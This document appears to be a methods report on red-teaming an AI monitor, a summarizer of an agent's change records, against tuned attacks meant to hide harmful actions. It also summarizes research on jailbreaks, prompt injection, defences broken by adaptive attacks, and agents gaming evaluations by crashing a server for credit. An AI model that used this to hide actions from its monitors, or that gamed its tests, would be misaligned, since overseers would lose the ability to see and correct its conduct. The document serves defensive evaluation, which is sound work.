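Dividing the episodes at random would defeat the purpose of holding any back, though it would be easier. Suppose the company randomly split the 600 harmful episodes, four for each of the 150 tasks, into 200 for tuning the attack, 200 for tuning the summarizer, and 200 held out. Each of the three other episodes from a held-out episode's task would have about a one-third chance of also being held out. The chance that all three are held out is about 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 4%, so about 96% of held-out episodes would share a task with an episode used for tuning. An attack that worked only on one project's build, or a summarizer prompt that fixed only one project's problem,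 could then appear to work on unseen cases.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem in a collection of photographs of computer hardware. When the images were split at random, 75% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping each group of near-duplicates on the same side of the split reduced this to zero.

Different tasks can also produce nearly the same record. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes distinct apps that look identical, or almost identical, in the form a detector receives. Change records from two software projects that use the same build tool could be just as similar. Before dividing the tasks, the company should strip timestamps and process numbers from the change records and compare what remains. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of entries two records share divided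 by the number of distinct entries across both. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* uses a threshold of 0.70 on this measure to remove near-duplicate conversations. The right threshold for change records is unknown, so someone should look at pairs just above and below whichever one the company chooses.

Even splitting the episodes by task may not be enough if all the tasks come from one source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to recognize malicious prompts using 18 datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, one classifier scored 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When he held out each dataset in turn, it scored 0.912. Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognizing where a prompt came from. The company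 should therefore take its harmful and harmless episodes from the same tasks, and hold out whole code repositories if it can.

The division also fails if the held-out results influence any choice about the summarizer. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) inspected the code of nine intrusion detectors that work on records of system events, which are similar to change records. Four of the detectors used the test labels to choose a model version or an alert threshold. In four configurations they reran, choosing the version without those labels lowered the detection score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors' ranking stayed the same, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

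*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis et al., 2026) avoids tuning on test data by using separate validation data for tuning choices. The company should also settle its summarizer's model, prompt and event filter before it opens the held-out tasks. Opening those tasks again for each new version would gradually make them part of the tuning.

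### Length limits and false alarms

Under key-fact scoring, a summarizer could get a miss rate of zero by copying the entire change record. The copy would always include the harmful effect, but it would be no more useful to the reader than the record itself. Miss rates should therefore be reported with a limit on summary length.

Research on ordinary summaries supports this. In human evaluations in *LenAtten* (2021), summaries became more complete as the permitted length rose. More complete summaries can also contain more padding. On meeting transcripts, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* found that GPT-5 included 81% of the key facts and DeepSeek-R1 54%, but only 64% of GPT-5's sentences contained a key fact, compared with 74% of DeepSeek-R1's. But in *Gavel* (2026), a test on long legal cases, length accounted for only a small part of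 the differences in score within a family of models.

The company also has to decide what happens when a summary runs over 200 words. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) cut overlong summaries at its length limit before anyone read them. If the company does the same, a summary that first mentions a login key at word 210 counts as a miss.

A short summary can mention the harmful effects and still mislead readers by making every routine change sound suspicious. They would investigate one harmless episode after another and eventually stop taking the warnings seriously. Detectors of malicious prompts can have the same problem. One that Fomin tested caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. He also gave a single language model four prompts for judging hidden instructions. It caught 11% of them with one prompt, at a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and 93%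 with another, at 18.9%. A developer who reported only the detection rate would seem to have made a large improvement, even though false alarms had also risen.

In the running example, the company adds 400 harmless episodes, eight for each held-out task. Blind readers rate how suspicious each summary seems on a scale from 0 to 100, and the company investigates any episode rated above a cutoff. Eight of the 400 harmless episodes are rated above it, a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the agent completes 1,000 harmless episodes a day, that means about 20 needless investigations a day.

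The company should choose a false-alarm rate it can tolerate and set the cutoff to match, using harmless episodes from the tasks for improving the summarizer. At a 2% rate, about 8 in 400 of those episodes would exceed the cutoff. If the company instead put the cutoff just above the highest rating that any of those episodes received, the number of episodes would determine the false-alarm rate. Suppose there are N of them and one new harmless episode, all from the same source and with no tied ratings. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest rating, so the new one exceeds the cutoff with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 0.25% with 400 episodes and 2% with 49. Moon and colleagues found intrusion detectors that set their cutoffs this way. When they kept only part of one detector's validation data, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the detector itself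 had not changed.

All later comparisons in the example keep the false-alarm rate at 2%. If a new summarizer makes harmless episodes sound more alarming, the company raises the cutoff until readers again flag 8 of the 400 harmless episodes. Raising the cutoff doesn't affect the miss rate from key-fact scoring, but readers may not flag some harmful episodes that they would have flagged at the old cutoff, so the company reports both the miss rate and the share of harmful episodes that readers flag.

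### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

Reassuring words in file names, code comments or commit messages could make a language model less able to tell harmful changes from harmless ones, or they could make it less willing to flag any change. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They asked eight language models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, changing only the text around the code. They varied the reputation of the code's author, the way the prompt framed the task, and the result of an earlier security check, with a reassuring and an alarming version of each.

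The wording often changed the answer. Averaged over the models, the share of vulnerable code detected differed between the two versions by 33.2% of the normal detection rate for framing, 23.5% for earlier results and 18.4% for the author's reputation. To see whether the models were also getting better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, the team used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 safe counterparts. Over 48 combinations of model and wording, each extra percentage point of vulnerable code detected came with an average of 0.994 points more safe code wrongly flagged. With LLaMA 3.3, for example, describing the author as an unsuccessful newcomer instead of a long-time contributor raised detections by 46 points and false alarms by 45.

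Closer inspection of a newcomer's code wouldn't explain the extra false alarms, though it might be reasonable, because it should find no flaws in safe code. The models' explanations also suggest that they were not inspecting the code more closely. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 correctly changed its answer from safe to vulnerable after reading that a security expert had written the code. It identified the real flaw in only two of those cases, and its explanation was clearly wrong in five.

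The result is good evidence that wording changes how readily a model flags code, but weaker evidence that it leaves intact the model's ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. Precision, the share of flagged code that was vulnerable, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. With equal numbers of safe and vulnerable samples, guessing would give 0.5. A model that can barely tell the two apart will flag more of both when it flags more readily, so the test could hardly show a loss of ability. Wording could reduce ability further in a summarizer that normally reports new login keys reliably.

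To tell the two effects apart, the harmless controls should use the same kinds of wording as the attacks. In the running example, 200 of the 400 harmless episodes are each matched to a harmful one. If the harmful episode adds an outsider's login key with a reassuring comment, its match adds a colleague's key that the task asked for, with a similar comment. The other 200 are ordinary runs, so that the false-alarm rate also reflects everyday work. SEAM likewise pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that differs in a single fact, such as a pool at 32 °C instead of 40 °C.

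If a reassuring comment makes readers flag fewer harmful episodes, the company needs the harmless twins to tell why. If readers also flag fewer twins, the comment has probably made them less willing to flag, and a lower cutoff may recover some of the lost detections. If they flag as many twins as before, the summaries have become worse at separating harmful changes from harmless ones, and the summarizer needs work.

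Matched wording also prevents a shortcut. If reassuring comments appeared only in attacks, a summarizer could score well by treating every such comment as a warning sign. *InjecGuard* (2024) found this kind of shortcut in detectors of malicious prompts, some of which flagged harmless sentences just because they contained the word "ignore". In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-alarm rate of a newer detector, Granite, rose from 1.8% on harmless prompts with one such trigger word to 10.6% on those with three, while two other detectors made no false alarms. When tuned attacks introduce a new kind of wording, the company should therefore add it to some of the twins and adjust the cutoff if the false-alarm rate moves away from 2%.

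### The static baseline

The company's testers write the 200 harmful episodes without examining the summarizer, so the attacks are static. They run the summarizer once on each episode. The judge marks six summaries as misses, a person confirms all six, and a check of a random sample of the rest finds no more. The static miss rate is 6 in 200, or 3%, with summaries of at most 200 words and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

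This figure measures how the summarizer performs against those attacks, with some sampling error. The company can use it to check whether a new version handles the same attacks worse, but not to predict the miss rate against anyone else's attacks, because the figure depends on which attacks the testers thought of. The same summarizer might have missed no effects if the attacks had been cruder, or 20 if they had been subtler.

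Holding out tasks shows whether a result carries over to new work, but it doesn't remove this limit, because the attacks on the new tasks still come from people who never saw how the summarizer responds. Fomin likewise warns that a classifier that does well on his held-out datasets may still fail against an attack designed to evade it.

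## Specifying the attacker and checking that it was strong enough

To measure how far a determined attacker could raise the miss rate above the 3% baseline, the company has to tune attacks against the summarizer itself. The result will depend on what the attacker knows, how many variants it can try and which actions the test rules out, so the company should set all three before testing.

### What a miss rate estimates

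Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate for a wider population, like the survival rate among patients in a clinical trial. Their main example is jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to comply with requests that it should refuse. They define the quantity being estimated by its success criteria, the range of goals that the test cases represent, the conditions under which the attacker works (such as its knowledge and resources), and how the evaluator combines several attempts at the same goal.

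For the summarizer, the success criteria come from the key-fact rule. The goals are the kinds of tasks and harmful effects the company drew its test set from, and the conditions describe the attacker. The 3% baseline therefore estimates how often, on tasks like these, a summary of at most 200 words leaves out a harmful effect when the attacker has never examined the summarizer and has one attempt.

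Allowing an attacker more attempts changes what its success rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method's figure was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older method's was based on a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

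They also varied how randomly a model chose its words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it gave others that had almost never succeeded a small chance on each attempt, enough to make at least one success in 49 likely.

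A summarizer's one-attempt miss rate also doesn't determine its best-of-k rate, which is the share of episodes in which at least one of k attempts is a miss. Suppose the one-attempt rate is 3%. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of a miss in every episode, 100 attempts will produce at least one miss in about 95% of episodes. If 3% of episodes always produce a miss and the rest never do, the best-of-100 rate is still 3%. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the company has to make repeated attempts at the same episodes.

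The one-attempt rate is more relevant if a reviewer would shut the agent down after the first summary that shows harm, and the best-of-k rate is more relevant if the attacker can retry without consequences.

An attack's success on the tasks used to tune it should also be distinguished from its success on new ones. The company tunes its attack on one set of 50 tasks and measures it on another, so its main figure is the one-attempt miss rate on held-out tasks.

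### What the attacker knows and may do

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice on testing defences for image classifiers, much of which also applies to change summarizers. It recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in computer security as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

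The summarizer's prompt is easy to replace, but an attacker can probably infer parts of it. Anyone who reads a few dozen summaries can see roughly how long they may be and what kind of detail they leave out. The company can still keep the prompt secret in deployment, as Anthropic does with its own summarizer, but it should give the attacker the prompt in the test.

Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tuned attacks against 12 defences for language models. Against one of them, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% with one.

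An attacker's access to a summarizer could take several forms:

| Access | What the attacker can do with it | When it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and the prompt, but no summaries from the company | Build a copy and tune against that | The model is on sale and the prompt has leaked |
| Summaries | Try a variant and read the result | The people who assign the tasks also receive the summaries |
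| Summaries and scores | Rank variants automatically | An insider can see the judge's verdicts or the readers' ratings |
| The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Calculate which changes to the record would most alter the summary | The summarizer runs on an openly available model |

The company gives its attacker the prompt, the rules of the event filter, and the summaries and scores from the tuning tasks. Seeing the scores adds little to seeing the summaries, because an attacker knows which effect it caused and can build its own judge to check whether a summary mentions it.

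The attack budget covers queries, computing time and human effort. One query means running an episode, summarizing its change record and scoring the summary. If that takes five minutes, 10,000 queries take about 35 days on one machine, or a little over eight hours on 100. The company could save time by editing old change records and summarizing those, but an edited record might describe something no agent could have done, so the company would need to confirm any promising result with a real episode.

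Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to defeat. A company deciding whether to rely on a summarizer needs to know both, which is a reason to measure the miss rate for attackers with different amounts of computing power.

The test also needs to limit what the attacker can do. The attacker may choose how the agent causes the harmful effect and what it writes to files while doing so. It may not tamper with the capture layer, edit the change record, alter the summarizer or abandon the assigned task. A real attacker might do any of these, so the company should list the exclusions next to the miss rate and test them separately.

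### How tuning works

Most adaptive attacks on language models follow a loop that Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps: propose, score, select and update. When the target is a summarizer, an attack policy, usually a language model, proposes several versions of a harmful episode. The agent runs them, the summarizer describes each one, and a scorer rates how much of the harm each summary conveys. The policy keeps the versions whose summaries convey the least and uses them to write the next batch. The loop continues until the budget runs out.

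The scorer has to measure partial progress. If it reports only "miss" or "no miss", every early attempt may get the same result, which doesn't show the policy which one came closest. Nasr and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no score turns the process into a random search. In their search attack, a separate model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents an attack generator that learns from pairs of attacks, compared by how far the target agent gets along a known sequence of malicious steps. Pairs with a larger difference in progress carry more weight. For the summarizer, the company can use ratings on the same 0-to-100 suspicion scale as its blind readers, and keep key-fact scoring for the final measurement.

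Search, reinforcement learning and human testers all fit this loop. In a search, the policy model stays the same and only its collection of past attempts grows. Nasr and colleagues generated eight new candidates per round and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. To keep the candidates varied, they sorted them into a grid by properties such as length and kept the best one in each cell. *T-MAP* (2026), an attack method for agents that use tools, also keeps the best attack in each cell of a grid.

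Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five tries for each test case. For human testing, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Hundreds of queries per case, but no training | Broad if the collection stays varied | It keeps reworking familiar ideas and stops improving |
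| Reinforcement learning | Many queries, plus a model that the team can train | The trained policy can write attacks for new tasks | It learns to exploit the scorer, or makes no progress for long periods |
| Human testers | The most time and money per attempt | Can include ideas that an automated method would not try | Skill and effort vary widely |

The competition and the search had 29 scenarios in common. Every scenario was beaten by at least one person, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, since up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. One or two hired testers are therefore unlikely to match the results of a large group.

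In the running example, the company uses search. On the held-out tasks, the policy can consult its best attempts from the tuning tasks, but it has to write a new attack for each episode and gets no feedback on it.

### Checking that the successes are real

A tuned attack can appear to succeed because it no longer causes harm. If the policy changes an episode so much that the agent never adds the outsider's login key, the summary will correctly leave the key out. The company therefore puts every tuned episode through the same checks as the static ones and replaces those that fail until it has 200 valid episodes. It also reports how many it replaced, because an attack that causes harm in only half of its episodes is less dangerous than its miss rate suggests.

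The policy may also learn to score well without fooling the summarizer. One attack by Nasr and colleagues aimed to make a model produce a certain phrase. The policy raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The team checked all its successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

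Agents that take tests can exploit scoring in the same way. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. On an internal cybersecurity test, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server. In at least 4.8% of the logs, they got credit for crashing the server instead. Other kinds of cheating occurred at rates between 0.1% and 0.3%, which shows how much the rate depends on the design of the individual test. They recommend closing the loopholes and reading the logs, with help from a language model when there are many.

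The company can make the judge harder to exploit by using one judge during tuning and another for the held-out tasks. A person should still confirm each miss, as in the static test. Reading even 68 summaries of 200 words each would take only about an hour.

### The miss rate at different budgets

The company saves a copy of the attack policy after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries on the tuning tasks. After tuning, each copy attempts each of the 200 held-out harmful episodes once. The static attacks provide the zero-query result.

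| Queries used for tuning | Misses in 200 episodes | Miss rate | Increase over the previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3% | – |
| 100 | 30 | 15% | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 58 | 29% | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 68 | 34% | 5 points |

The first 100 queries raise the miss rate fivefold, so even an attacker limited to that many is much more dangerous than the static test suggested. The last 9,000 queries add only 10 misses, and chance could account for some of that increase. The curve is levelling off, but 34% is the miss rate for this attacker at 10,000 queries, and a better attacker or more queries might raise it.

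Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps an attack takes and checking that its success rate no longer rises. The company would need 20,000 queries for this check. They also suggest removing the limit on how far an attack may alter its input, since any attack should then succeed every time. If one doesn't, the testers have made a mistake. A comparable check for the summarizer is to cut its word limit from 200 to 10. If the measured miss rate hardly changes, something is probably wrong with the test.

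Plotting the miss rate on the tuning tasks also helps. If it rises to 60% there but stays at 5% on the held-out tasks, the policy has learned to exploit details of particular projects. A company can then take little reassurance from the 5% if its attacker can practise on the project they will target. If the rate on the tuning tasks falls as the budget grows, the tuning procedure probably has a fault, because a larger budget should never make the attack weaker.

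### Robust summarizer or stuck attacker

If the miss rate had stayed at 3% at every budget, that could have meant either that the summarizer was robust or that the attacker had got stuck. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet people succeeded in every scenario that both they and the search attempted. The team's reinforcement learning attack on one defence scored poorly at first, then found a few partial successes midway through training and improved rapidly. If the team had stopped before then, it could have mistaken the defence for a strong one.

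One check is to repeat the tuning from scratch. Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs of their search, and Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that found it effective to use at least 10 random starting points when attacking image classifiers. If three tuning runs against the summarizer ended at miss rates of 4%, 5% and 31%, a company that stopped after the first two would have underestimated how often an attack can make the summarizer miss harmful actions. The company should publish the result of every run.

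Repeating a method won't help if it is unsuitable, so the company should also try a different kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that several nearly identical attacks add little. After a search, the company could bring in human testers and should give them the same description of the summarizer that the policy received.

The tuned attacker should also do better than one that ignores feedback. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and simply sent each one to a model 50 times, with its responses set to be highly random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best method in the original study reportedly succeeded 88% of the time on that model, though a different judge was used. Much of the success of some elaborate attacks may therefore come from repetition. To measure how much feedback adds, the company can compare the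 tuned attacker with a policy that proposes variants at random, using the same number of queries and attempts.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) recommends checking an attack for known faults on a small random sample before running it on every case, since some faults would make the full run useless. It also warns that a stronger attack might still succeed even when the paper's checks find no problem.

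### Planting a blind spot

A more direct way to test an attacker is to run it on a system with a known weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* for image classifiers, which small changes to an image can fool. They kept the part of each classifier that extracts features from the image and retrained the final step so that at least one small change to each test image was sure to fool it. Then they ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the altered classifier. If the attack missed the planted weakness, its failure against the original classifier was no evidence that the original lacked one.

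Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed, meaning their attacks found the planted weakness in fewer than 95% of cases. One attack found it only 4% of the time because of a bug in the evaluation code. With the bug fixed and a longer run, that attack found the weakness every time and reduced the original classifier's accuracy under attack from a reported 60% to at most 1%.

To apply this to the summarizer, the company makes a copy that leaves out harmful effects under conditions the company chose in advance. On all other episodes, the copy should behave like the original. The attacker doesn't know that these conditions exist.

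The blind spot has to be hard to find by luck but possible to find through feedback. Suppose it depends on three arbitrary features of the episode, such as the name of the working directory, each with 20 possible values, and only one of the 8,000 combinations triggers it. A random attacker with 1,000 queries has about a 12% chance of finding that combination. If the summary becomes a little vaguer each time one feature matches, an attacker that uses the feedback can find the right values one feature at a time, in at most 60 queries. If the summary doesn't change until all three match, even an excellent attacker can only guess.

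Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. They then compare the attack with a random one. If the attack doesn't succeed that often on any version, it fails the test. If the random attack does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

The company should plant one blind spot in the event filter and another in the language model that writes the summary, and test them separately. In one of the evaluations that failed, the defence combined a classifier with a detector for manipulated images, but the attack targeted only the classifier. An attack that targeted both reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%. A summarizer's attacker could similarly use its whole budget on the language model and never discover that the filter drops certain events.

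Finding the blind spot is necessary but doesn't prove that the attacker is strong. Two of the 13 evaluations passed this test despite being flawed. In one, the attack worked but the testers had applied it incorrectly to the real classifier. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that a random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time. An attack can also fail the test and still break a real defence, as four of the improved attacks did. If the company's attacker can't find the blind spot, a low miss rate on the real summarizer is weak evidence that the summarizer is robust, but confirmed misses still count.

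### Attacker models that refuse or underperform

Developers train most commercial language models to refuse harmful requests, so these models may refuse to write harmful episodes. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem in their reinforcement learning attacks by using a model without safety training. A company that can't get one should count refusals. If its model refuses 40% of the time, 10,000 queries produce only 6,000 attacks. The model may also refuse most often when asked for critical effects, which would make the summarizer look best where a miss would do the most damage, so the company should report refusals by severity grade.

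Weak attempts are harder to notice than refusals. The model may write an episode that meets the instructions but makes no serious effort to mislead the summarizer, because of its training or a lack of skill. Carlini and colleagues advise trying any new attack on a system with known weaknesses. For this test, the company could use an early version of its summarizer that missed many effects. It could also ask a human tester to spend an hour improving some of the model's best attempts. If the tester quickly turns several of them into misses, the model was not a strong enough attacker, and the company needs a different one before it can trust a low miss rate.

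### Storing successful attacks

By the end of the test, the company has a collection of harmful episodes that its own summarizer fails to report. Nasr and colleagues published examples of their successful attacks and argued that keeping their results private would be more dangerous, because developers would keep trusting weak defences. Most of the defences they tested came from published research, but a company whose summarizer is in use can serve much of the same purpose by publishing the threat model, the budget curve and the results of its checks without the attacks.

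The company should encrypt the successful episodes, store them apart from its ordinary logs, and record who opens them. It should run them only on isolated machines with test accounts and invented data. The login keys and servers in the episodes should have no use outside the test, so a stolen episode can't give anyone access to a real system.

Leaks would also spoil later tests. Hamin and Edelman found agents searching the internet for the answers to published security challenges. If the held-out episodes became public, they could end up in the training data of a future summarizer, which might then recognize them without getting better at reporting new attacks. The episodes could also reach the training data from inside the company, so the people who work on improving the summarizer should not have access to them.

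## Measuring the gap between fixed and tuned attacks

The miss rate is 3% for the company's fixed attacks and 34% for its tuned attacks. If only the tuning differs, the gap shows how much a test with fixed attacks would have understated the danger. Published comparisons often change something else too, usually the number of attempts.

### Separating tuning from retries

To see how much retries matter, the company gives both attackers ten attempts at each of the 200 held-out combinations of task and harmful effect. The testers write ten versions of every static attack in advance, and the tuned policy writes ten versions of each of its attacks. Neither attacker gets feedback between attempts, because that would be further tuning. The company calculates the one-attempt rate from the first version and the best-of-ten rate from all ten.

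| Attacker | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 3% (6 of 200) | 9% (18 of 200) |
| Tuned with 10,000 queries | 34% (68 of 200) | 52% (104 of 200) |

The tasks, effects, word limit, judge and number of attempts are the same for the 3% and 34% results, so the 31-point rise comes from the attacker's practice against the summarizer. The 49-point rise from 3% to 52% includes the effects of both this tuning and retries. If the company reported all 49 points as the effect of tuning, it would overstate the one-attempt effect by 18 points.

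The 49 points can also be split between tuning and retries in more than one way. Counting tuning first gives 31 points for tuning and 18 for retries, while counting retries first gives 43 for tuning and 6 for retries. The company should therefore publish all four rates and let readers choose the comparison that fits their attacker.

The gap might also partly reflect who wrote the attacks, since people wrote the static ones and a model wrote the tuned ones. To check, the company has the policy write 200 attacks before any tuning. If the summarizer misses seven of these, or 3.5%, the change of writer explains almost none of the gap.

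The gap is safer to report as a difference than as a ratio. The tuned attacks succeed about 11 times as often as the static ones, but if the static attacks had produced four misses instead of six, the ratio would have been 17, while the difference would have grown by only one percentage point.

### Tuned attacks on held-out tasks

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was first published in January 2025 and makes a comparison similar to the one between 3% and 34%. CAISI tested an AI agent rather than a change summarizer. An attack succeeded if instructions planted in an email, file or web page made the agent carry out a harmful task.

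The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. This model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor, so a test using only those attacks would have shown a large improvement in security.

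CAISI then organized a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The team developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on held-out office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the setting.

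The held-out tasks were the users' assignments, so the 81% shows that the attacks carried over to new assignments, but not that they would carry over to new kinds of harm. The model is also two years old, so the result is good historical evidence that a fixed test can be wrong by 70 points, but it doesn't show how vulnerable today's agents are.

CAISI measured the effect of retries separately, on five selected harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. These figures can't be combined with the 11% and 81% because they come from a different set of tasks.

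The 57% average also combined attacks that differed widely in success rate and severity. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It much less often completed a task that involved stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then sending a ransom demand. The company should calculate the gap separately for each severity grade, since tuning might help an attacker hide a new login key more than it helps hide a deleted directory.

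### Feedback with the number of attempts held fixed

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested whether attackers benefit from feedback or only from repeated attempts. In each of their 21 scenarios, a language model did a job, such as reviewing code or extracting action items from a meeting transcript, and an attacker controlled part of what it read. None of the jobs was summarizing a change record. The attacker usually tried to make the model output something, such as a secret or an approval, whereas someone attacking a change summarizer wants it to omit a harmful action.

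Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and defender, in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender began each round with no memory of earlier ones. After one round, attackers had beaten Gemini in 1% of contests and had never beaten Opus or GPT-5.4. After 15 rounds, they had beaten Opus in 7.9%, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%, and the rates were still rising.

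This comparison resembles the one between 3% and 52%, because the attacker gains both feedback and 14 more attempts. The scenarios probably also widened the gap. The team revised them partly so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which makes first-round success less likely.

A smaller experiment separates the two effects. On three of the scenarios, every attacker had 15 attempts, but some could see their previous attempts and the defender's replies, while others could see neither. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. In two of the 13 wins, the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired. Excluding these leaves 11 wins to none.

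Feedback therefore accounted for most or all of the success in these three scenarios. With only 36 contests, the true success rate without feedback could be as high as about 10%. Repetition can matter much more in other settings, as it did in the jailbreak test by Chouldechova and colleagues, so the company has to measure the effects of both feedback and repetition.

The size of the gap also depends on the attacker. In the full set of contests, Opus succeeded as an attacker in 17%, Gemini in 12% and GPT-5.4 in 5%. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that 15 rounds of adaptation were much less dangerous. In the experiment on feedback, Opus won 11 of the 13 contests.

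The attacker also won less often when the defender remembered earlier rounds. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, it won 31 of 54 contests against defenders that started each round afresh and 17 of 54 against defenders that kept the conversation. The attacker's instructions wrongly described the defenders with memory as starting afresh, which might have put the attacker at a disadvantage, but it won only 8 of 54 with instructions written for a continuing conversation.

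The company's summarizer processes one episode at a time, so it resembles the defenders without memory. If a later version also receives the agent's previous summaries, the company will need to measure both the static and tuned rates again.

Both rates must also use the same scoring rule. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in the 945 contests under their main rule. A broader rule, which also counted protected text quoted in refusals, gave 152. Their conference abstract reports slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. These differences are small compared with the 31-point gap in the running example, but they could create or hide a gap of a few points.

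### Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or against instructions planted in a language model's input. None is a change summarizer. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of tuned attacks |
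|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
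| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. The team used each defence's original test where it could, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

Results for defences trained on known attacks are especially relevant to a company that plans to improve its summarizer with examples of past misses. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train models to resist generated attacks, in the hope that the resistance will extend to new ones. MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but the rate was 96% when Nasr and colleagues ran their search on the same benchmark. The 2% rate was accurate for attacks like those already known, but it was almost useless for predicting how often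 a search would succeed.

These comparisons mix the effects of tuning and retries more than CAISI's does. The search could spend all its queries, up to 800, on the same case it was scored on, whereas the company's policy averaged 50 queries per tuning episode and had none for the held-out episodes. The rate could therefore be much lower under the company's conditions than the 96% under Nasr and colleagues' conditions.

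The gap was even larger in their human competition, where the fixed attack succeeded in 0% of the scenarios and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%. The second figure measures what a large group can eventually find.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI code reviewers, which judge changes instead of summarizing them. In that work, iteratively refined attacks hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities, while blunt fixed wording could backfire by raising suspicion.

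### When a reused attack is a static attack

Intrusion detectors that read system records are the technology most similar to change summarizers. Many of them turn the record into a provenance graph, where points represent processes, files and network connections, and the lines between them represent events such as reading a file. A detector learns what normal activity looks like and usually just raises an alert when something differs, rather than writing an account of what happened.

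An attacker can try to evade such a detector by making malicious activity look normal, which researchers call a mimicry attack. In *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues developed evasion tactics against existing detectors and traced the weakness to systematic design choices. They also released their code, which later teams could run against new detectors.

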